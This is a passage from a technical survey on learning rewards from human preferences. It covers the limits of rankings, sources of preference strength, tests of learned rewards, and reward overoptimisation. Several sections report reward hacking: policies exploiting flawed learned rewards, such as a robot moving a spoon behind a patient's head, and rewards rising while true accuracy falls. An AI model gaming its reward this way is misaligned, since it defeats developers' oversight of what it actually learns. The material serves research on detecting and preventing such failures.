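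*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100. Model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better by 99.6 in total. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. A trade-off between prompts could cause this, but so could overfitting or noisy labels.

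### One strategy for many queries

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a language model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, plus a rule for choosing among them. The model turns each query into an internal representation and then picks a strategy based on that representation, possibly at random. Two queries with the same representation therefore have the same probability of getting each strategy. Post-training can change how the model represents queries and which strategy it picks, but it adds no new strategies.

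In the simplest example, the model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The next table gives a version with specific numbers.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C is not the best strategy for any query, but it has the highest total. A standard reward fit follows the Borda count, so it picks A, because A wins 67% of its comparisons and C wins 50%. If C's rewards were instead 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would be 1.1 and A would be the right choice. Any method that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

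The problem disappears if the model can recognise query 3. The rankings are then enough to find the policy that uses B for query 3 and A for the other two, for a total of 3.

### How much rankings can cost

To measure the possible loss, Zhao and colleagues treat queries as voters and strategies as candidates. Voting theorists call this loss distortion and define it as the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total reward to the winner's. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) credits Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein with introducing the idea in 2006, and illustrates it with a two-candidate election in which the winner can have a third of the best candidate's total reward.

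Suppose half the voters prefer P to Q, half prefer Q to P, and each voter divides one unit of reward between the two candidates. The rankings are tied, so a rule that uses only rankings could choose P. But P's supporters may be almost indifferent, giving each candidate about 0.5, while Q's supporters give Q the full unit. Q's average reward is then about 0.75 and P's is about 0.25.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that without a restriction like the limit of one unit per voter, rankings provide no significant information about total reward, since one voter could care a million times more than the rest.

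Zhao and colleagues' main theorem applies to any pretrained model and any training algorithm that learns only from rankings. For some true reward, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best achievable average by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of strategies. This holds even if the algorithm can collect unlimited error-free comparisons during training, and even if the rewards for each query sum to one.

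1. Divide the queries into k groups at random. If there are far more queries than the model can tell apart, some division leaves the groups almost evenly mixed within each representation, however the model learns to represent queries.
2. Give each group a different favourite strategy, and let all groups rank the remaining strategies in the same order. Train the model on these rankings.
3. For each representation, find a group whose favourite the model uses at most 1/k of the time. There must be one, because the model divides its choices among k favourites.
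4. Now choose the sizes of the rewards. Let that group get almost all its reward from its favourite, while every strategy is worth about 1/m to the other groups. These rewards agree with the rankings, so the algorithm would have produced the same model.

With 100 strategies and 10 groups, the trained model earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per query. Always using the neglected group's favourite would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 5.7 times as much. Craig Boutilier and colleagues used similar rewards for ordinary elections in 2012. The random division is new, and it extends the argument to a model that can treat some queries differently from others.

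The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a real system will lose. In the proof, the rewards are chosen based on what the algorithm does, and the groups are random, so the best strategy for a query is unrelated to any feature the model could recognise. In practice, questions that call for caution often share features. Developers also can't fill in the formula, because nobody knows how many strategies a real network has.

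### Why noise sometimes solves the problem

If people make mistakes in a known way, a developer can infer the sizes of reward gaps from how often people choose each option. For example, if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same temperature for every prompt, enough repeated comparisons would determine all the gaps for queries 1, 2 and 3 in a common unit. The developer could then work out that C has the highest total. The theorem about error-free rankings doesn't apply to such data.

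Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for noisy choices, but it assumes a different relation between choices and rewards:

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{u(y)}{u(y)+u(y')}$$

where u is the true reward. Here the choice rate depends on the ratio of the two rewards instead of the gap. If people choose the better answer 90% of the time, the rewards could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.009 and 0.001. A medical prompt and a spelling prompt could therefore produce identical choices even though the medical one matters a hundred times more. Under this assumption, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to m.

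Setting u = e^r turns this formula into the usual one, and the data determine r up to a constant for each prompt. If r measures what people value, the constant is harmless because it shifts the rewards of all responses to the prompt equally. If u measures what people value, adding a constant to r multiplies all of that prompt's rewards by the same factor, which changes how much the prompt counts. Choice data can't show whether r or u is the right measure, because both predict the same choice probabilities. The theorem depends on leaving each prompt's scale free. If the rewards for each prompt had to sum to one, their ratios would determine them exactly.

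Logistic noise also helps when a method pools the choices of different voters, although some loss remains. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, recall that with error-free votes, the Borda count has no finite limit on its distortion, whatever the number of candidates. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R and voters follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the distortion is at most

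$$R\,\frac{1+e^{-R}}{1-e^{-R}}$$

This limit is 4.1 for R = 4 and 8.0 for R = 8, for any number of candidates. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that no voting rule can guarantee less than half this limit when there are many candidates and each voter makes one comparison. The limit rises with R because people make fewer mistakes, which makes their choices more like error-free rankings. A reward model that receives the prompt can do better than these pooled votes, but only with enough comparisons to estimate the gaps for each prompt.

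Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice rates measure importance at all. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so a Bradley–Terry fit would score the two improvements as about equally important. This argument holds even if people choose very consistently, because a rater can be certain about a trivial difference.

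### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues suggest that rankings may discourage careful reasoning for the same reason that C lost under the Borda count. Backtracking, or stopping to reconsider an earlier step, sometimes catches an error, but on most questions it only makes the answer longer. They found that most of the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's reasoning was unnecessary.

One experiment tested how raters might respond to backtracking, using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of the rater. The model compared pairs of correct answers generated for questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, where only one answer in each pair backtracked. When the pair consisted of the shortest answer with backtracking and the shortest without, the model chose the one without in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the benchmark and the instructions.

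This confirms only half of the explanation. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test left out the cases where backtracking helps. A rater would presumably prefer a correct answer with backtracking over a wrong answer without it. To find out whether rankings undervalue backtracking, we would also need to know how often it corrects an answer and how much that is worth.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

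Whitfill and Slocum prove their own impossibility result using only two prompts. Suppose one model is better on the first prompt and another is better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but both would label every pair of responses identically. An algorithm given only these labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them. Unlike the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, this result does not quantify the loss.

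Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6–10% longer per pair than a simple choice. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. They then changed the DPO loss so that the implicit reward gap should match the stated amount w:

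$$\big(\text{implicit reward gap} - w\big)^2$$

This recovers the right trade-offs from unlimited data if a dollar is worth the same on every prompt and raters report their values accurately. The raters didn't pay real money, so both assumptions are hard to check.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model they preferred overall as well as judge each prompt. Training with stated amounts favoured the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, training with stated amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with both counted as right if the rater was indifferent. So stated amounts helped when the methods disagreed, but rankings alone usually led to the right model.

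In a simulation where another reward model supplied exact reward gaps, training on the gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Real raters can't supply error-free gaps, so this estimate is optimistic. Results were more mixed when the gaps came from real raters.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
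| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training with amounts moved effort from style to substance, as intended. But both models did little better than chance over all pairs, and both Arena-Hard win rates were very low. The experiments also changed both the loss function and the data. IPO, the DPO variant described earlier that aims for the same gap in every pair, would be a fairer control because it differs from the new method only in ignoring the amounts.

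Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is a mistake. The model describes how people's choices vary for a given reward gap, and it doesn't restrict how often different gaps occur in a dataset.

### Ratings of strength

A cheaper option is to ask raters whether a response is slightly better, better or much better than the other. Developers can then train the reward model to score the chosen response further above the other when the rating is stronger. The usual version assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, so "much better" means three times as large a difference in reward as "slightly better" on every prompt.

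Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether such ratings carry information. They used HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and set aside one rater from each comparison, keeping the comparisons where all the other raters agreed on the better response. The remaining rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their ratings were weak and 100% when they were strong. Strong ratings therefore indicate more reliable preferences, but this check can't show that the ratings are evenly spaced.

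They also worked out when known reward leads would reveal how noisy people's choices are on a particular prompt. A single comparison of two responses is never enough, because a larger gap with more noise gives the same choice probability. A second comparison of the same two responses is enough if its known lead is different. With three responses and one comparison of each pair, the lead of X over Z must differ from the sum of the leads of X over Y and Y over Z. If those two leads are 1 each, a lead of 3 for X over Z would work, but a lead of 2 would not. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data met either condition, 11 of them because the same pair appeared more than once with different ratings. Their method therefore estimates the noise from features shared across prompts.

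With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method beat ordinary DPO on 65% of 800 test prompts, as scored by a separate reward model. But besides using strength ratings, the full method corrects for response length and estimates the noise. With strength ratings alone, the win rate over ordinary DPO was 54.8%. With a 1-billion-parameter model it was 50.6%, which is no clear improvement.

### Response times and agreement

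Other signs of preference strength can be collected without asking raters an extra question. When one option is much better, people often decide faster and raters tend to agree more. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals only to order comparisons by strength. It groups similar comparisons, such as those by one rater, and sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward so that stronger preferences have larger reward gaps between the two options.

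The loss treats the gaps as scores in a ranking and adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom. Suppose two comparisons have learned gaps of 2 and 0.5. The probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1} = 0.46$$

If response times suggest the opposite order, the probability is 0.14, so training pushes the gaps towards reversing their order. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The method assumes only that faster choices within a group are stronger, so it doesn't require converting seconds into units of reward.

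In simulations, the method matched an ordinary fit with 61–83% as many comparisons. On MultiPref, a real dataset with four judgements per pair, using agreement among raters improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and the model matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated strength of preference improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because they included the time raters spent filling in other ratings and explaining their choices.

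Using 30% fewer pairs doesn't reduce labour by 30% if each pair needs four judgements. Agreement also has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum found in choice rates. It doesn't measure how much a difference matters, since four raters will agree about a spelling mistake as readily as about dangerous advice. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward gives the right response to a prompt the highest score, so the improvement doesn't show that agreement helps with trade-offs between prompts.

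### Fixed thresholds

Judging single responses against fixed thresholds can determine both the average and the spread of a response's reward. If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, they also put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, which pairwise choices can't do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tested this approach on several datasets. With training data from MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry fit to between 78.4% and 82.1% for the versions with thresholds. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, one of those versions scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry fit's 59.3%.

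The threshold labels in these tests came from a separate reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the improvement may come partly from copying a stronger judge. The identification argument also requires knowing the share of judgements in which a response clears each threshold, but each response here had only one score. Repeated human judgements of the same response would be a better test.

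### Choosing a source of strength

| Source | Added assumption | Measured gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to pay | A dollar means the same on every prompt | Right model in 90% of three-prompt tests, against 83% | People may misjudge amounts they don't have to pay |
| Ratings of strength | Steps between ratings are equal | 54.8% wins over DPO with an 8-billion-parameter model | "Much better" covers very different gaps |
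| Response time | Faster choices are stronger within a group | 17–39% less data in simulations, none on MultiPref | Reading and form-filling also take time |
| Agreement | More agreement means a larger gap | 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 | Raters can agree about trivial differences |
| Fixed thresholds | Rewards follow a bell curve, and thresholds mean the same everywhere | 6.7–10.4 points on RewardBench after training on MultiPref | Standards may shift between prompts |

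Response times and agreement mainly help a model learn the order of responses from fewer pairs. A developer worried about trade-offs between prompts needs judgements on a scale shared by all prompts. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result showing that, with m candidates, roughly log² m questions about the size of rewards are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. In ordinary elections that number is per voter, which here would mean per prompt, so the total number of questions could still be large.

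Before paying for such data, developers can repeat Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt test. They would show raters two models' answers to the same few prompts, ask which set they prefer, and check whether the learned reward gives that set the higher total. The sample should include rare prompts with serious consequences, because a random sample might contain only small differences in wording, for which rankings work well.

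## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

The usual test of a learned reward is held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which people chose the response with the higher learned reward. The new comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good result shows that the learned reward correctly ranks pairs like those it was trained on. It doesn't show whether the differences between rewards are the right size, or how well the learned reward will score the outputs of a policy trained on it.

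If people's choices are noisy, even the true reward predicts them with an accuracy well below 100%. If people pick the better response 73% of the time in every pair, the true reward has an accuracy of 73%. Two people judging the same pair would agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so agreement between raters understates the accuracy a reward can reach.

Developers can use the same labels to roughly check the size of the gaps by measuring calibration. They take the pairs for which the reward predicts, say, an 80% chance of winning and see whether the favoured response won in about 80% of them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of public reward models that choose the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but some did better on one measure than on the other. Calibration is little help with very large gaps because their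 predicted probabilities are all close to 100%.

### Rewards that differ only in their random seed

Two rewards can be equally accurate and still favour different outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 language models five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

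The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of several new summaries and scored its picks with the other models.

| Summaries to pick from | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Same pick by two models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
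| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

With 64 summaries to choose from, about a quarter of the apparent gain disappears when models with different pretraining do the scoring. Less than half of that loss appears when the scoring models have the same pretraining. The loss is a better warning sign than models picking different summaries, which may be harmless if the best summaries are nearly equal in quality. The models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

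More recent reward models also vary with the training seed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model's overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark varied by only about 0.011 across five seeds, but its score on one measure of subtle preferences varied by 0.072.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, cancels some of these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. A single model's picks beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation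 after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

The ensembles of reward models didn't prevent errors that all their members made. In a chatbot task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's responses were. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member gave these outputs high scores, so developers couldn't have detected the errors by looking for disagreement between members.

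Using models from different developers isn't reliable either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, one of which was the model in training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the reward models. Suppose every model scores lists 2 points too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were worth 2 points more and the models were right, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward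 models reduces the damage from optimisation when the average is close to the true reward, but a shared error keeps the average away from the true reward however many models there are.

Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

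In the tests, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

### High accuracy from the wrong feature

A learned reward can have high accuracy because it relies on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 simulated preferences between runs of a simulated robot. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

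| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the spoon moved backwards, even after it had passed the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Poor training doesn't explain this, because the failed policies had higher learned rewards than the successful ones (last two columns). In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the results, although accuracy had already been high.

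Anyone measuring success would notice the robots' failures in that study. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious failure in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a public reward model that scores runs from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

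Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random successful run higher than a random failed one 85% of the time. The rate was only 54% for wrong-drawer failures, but these made up 17% of all failures. It was about 91% for the other failures, in most of which the robot made little progress.

Training made wrong-drawer runs more common because they scored well above the other failures. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights outputs by the exponential of their reward. A type of output therefore becomes more common, at least at first, if its average learned reward is higher than that of the outputs it could replace, even if it scores no higher than a success.

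Developers can check this before training by sorting the current policy's outputs into types and comparing their average learned rewards. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would lead to more wrong-block stacks. Training then raised these stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, but developers need to know which failures to look for, and the current policy must already produce some examples of them.

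### Rewards that fail with a new policy

When developers alternate between training a policy and collecting comparisons of its outputs, they may end up with a good policy and a poor reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how much they trained the original policy while learning the reward. More of this training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

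The researchers think a well-practised policy produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons give little information about the clumsy movements a new policy begins with. In a small grid world with two rooms, rewards from a single network gave inconsistent results, but when the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Extra practice had no clear effect in the grid worlds, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs in larger systems.

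*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the retraining test on rewards corrected with feedback. New policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A retraining test therefore needs to run at least as long as the planned training.

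### Why a more accurate reward can train a policy more slowly

Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, but the size affects how fast a policy learns. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average. In the simplest kind of policy, each output has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and without a KL penalty training changes that number at the rate

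$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \text{average reward}\big]$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A, B and C 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and their rewards are 3, 2 and 0. The number for A starts rising at 0.2 × (3 − 1.2) = 0.36. Another reward might score them 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with large gaps only between answers that the policy almost never gives. It could rank every answer correctly, but the number for A would start rising about 14 times more slowly.

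In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own outputs. They prove that as this variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its variance is low enough.

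They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model as the true reward. The table shows some of the rewards they used, on a common scale.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
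| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the policy's true reward sometimes fell.

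After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them constructed to have low variance, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how much accuracy usually matters. A reward model with high variance can still be inaccurate. In another experiment, training on the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Accuracy on a standard dataset can also be misleading. In the table, the reward learned from UltraFeedback was much less accurate on the policy's own outputs.

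### How well benchmarks predict the result of training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predicts results in use. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right response and three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. That task depends only on the order of the scores a reward model gives the answers, so accuracy should predict it well.

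The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model.

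One part of the benchmark does test the gaps between scores. It includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the gaps among the correct answers.

Later results are less encouraging. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores a ranking mistake if the wrong responses score below the policy's average, since training will usually make those responses less likely. The modified version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

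Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very unlikely outputs have little effect, but only if training is short enough. The less likely the outputs are, the longer training can be. In the earlier example, a response went from 0.01% of replies to 94% because training continued until it reached the best policy for the learned reward.

For personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and that two other benchmarks had lower correlations. *R-Align* (2026) reports a more promising result for reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Ordinary reward models give no reasons to check,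 so developers can use a benchmark to discard bad candidates but still need to test the rest with the policy they will train.

### A test procedure

The following tests begin with a trial optimisation run, after which developers can examine the outputs that the learned reward actually encourages.

1. **Collect fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs.** Show people one response from the optimised policy and one from the reference policy, without saying which is which. Compare the optimised policy's win rate with the rate that the learned reward predicts. With 400 pairs, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so a predicted 90% against an observed 60% is a clear failure. So is a win rate that falls from one checkpoint to the next while the learned reward rises. A random sample can miss rare failures, since there is a 5% chance that 300 outputs contain no example of a failure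 that occurs once in 100. Developers should therefore also label the highest-scoring outputs and any type that training has made much more common, such as lists.

2. **Measure disagreement across seeds.** Fit several rewards to the same comparisons, preferably starting from different pretrained models, and put them on a common scale. Compare reward gaps, since raw scores can differ by a constant for each prompt. The test fails if the reward used in training shows a much larger gain than the others do. This also helps explain a failure in the first test. If the rewards disagree about the new outputs, more comparisons of those outputs should help. If they agree with one another but not with people, they probably share an error, and the developer needs to look for a misleading feature.

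3. **Score cases with known answers.** Use pairs for which the developer can establish the better output without relying on raters' impressions, such as sums, code with tests, or an agent's run with the full record of its errors. Include pairs that separate features which usually occur together, such as length and caution. The test fails if the worse output scores higher, or if the learned reward rises during training while the share of correct answers falls. This can reveal errors that the raters and all the reward models share, but only in the kinds of cases the developer includes. Another language model's opinion is not a known answer. Afrin and Shihab found that two outside judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

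4. **Retrain from scratch.** Freeze the reward and train again from the reference policy with a new seed, for at least as long as the planned training. If other models will use the reward, repeat this with one of them. The test fails if the new policy does clearly worse than the first on fresh labels or known answers. To find out why, compare the two policies' average learned rewards, as Tien and colleagues did. If the worse policy has the higher learned reward, the reward is wrong. If it has the lower one, training failed to find behaviour that the reward would have favoured, and the developer should check whether the reward variance on the new policy's outputs is too low.

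## Deciding how hard to optimise against the learned reward

A learned reward that passes these tests still contains errors. How much they matter depends on how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. Too little optimisation misses improvements that the reward scores correctly, while too much favours outputs that score well because of the errors.

### How optimisation multiplies an error

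Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, scoring one response d too high and the others correctly multiplies that response's odds by

$$e^{d/\beta}$$

For d = 4, the factor is 55 at β = 1 and 8.9 million at β = 0.25.

The next table shows what this means for responses of different rarity. It assumes that all responses have the same true reward, that the learned reward is 4 too high for one of them, and that people compared pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy.

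| Reference probability of the response | Most the error can add to the average log loss | β at which it makes up half of all replies | KL from reference at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000004 | 0.29 | 6.2 |

Making the response 100 times rarer makes the error's effect on the log loss 100 times smaller, but the policy needs only 2.3 more nats of KL divergence to give the response half the time. A tighter KL limit helps. With a limit of 1 nat, the policy can give the response in the second row at most about 16% of the time.

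### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which picks the response with the highest learned reward out of n.

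As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. With x for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; x\,(a - b\,x), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; x\,(a - b\log x)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

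The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models and more comparisons, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL as a smaller policy's.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. The penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

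Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting responses with high scores then gives

$$\text{true gain} = \text{learned gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths but not beyond it.

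DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

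Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs, and developers choose these pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy picks suitable responses without regard to reward. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

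$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives the two limits separately.

1. **The KL limit.** For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean. For a bell curve, the log term is at most t²s²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2. The best choice of t makes this s√(2K).
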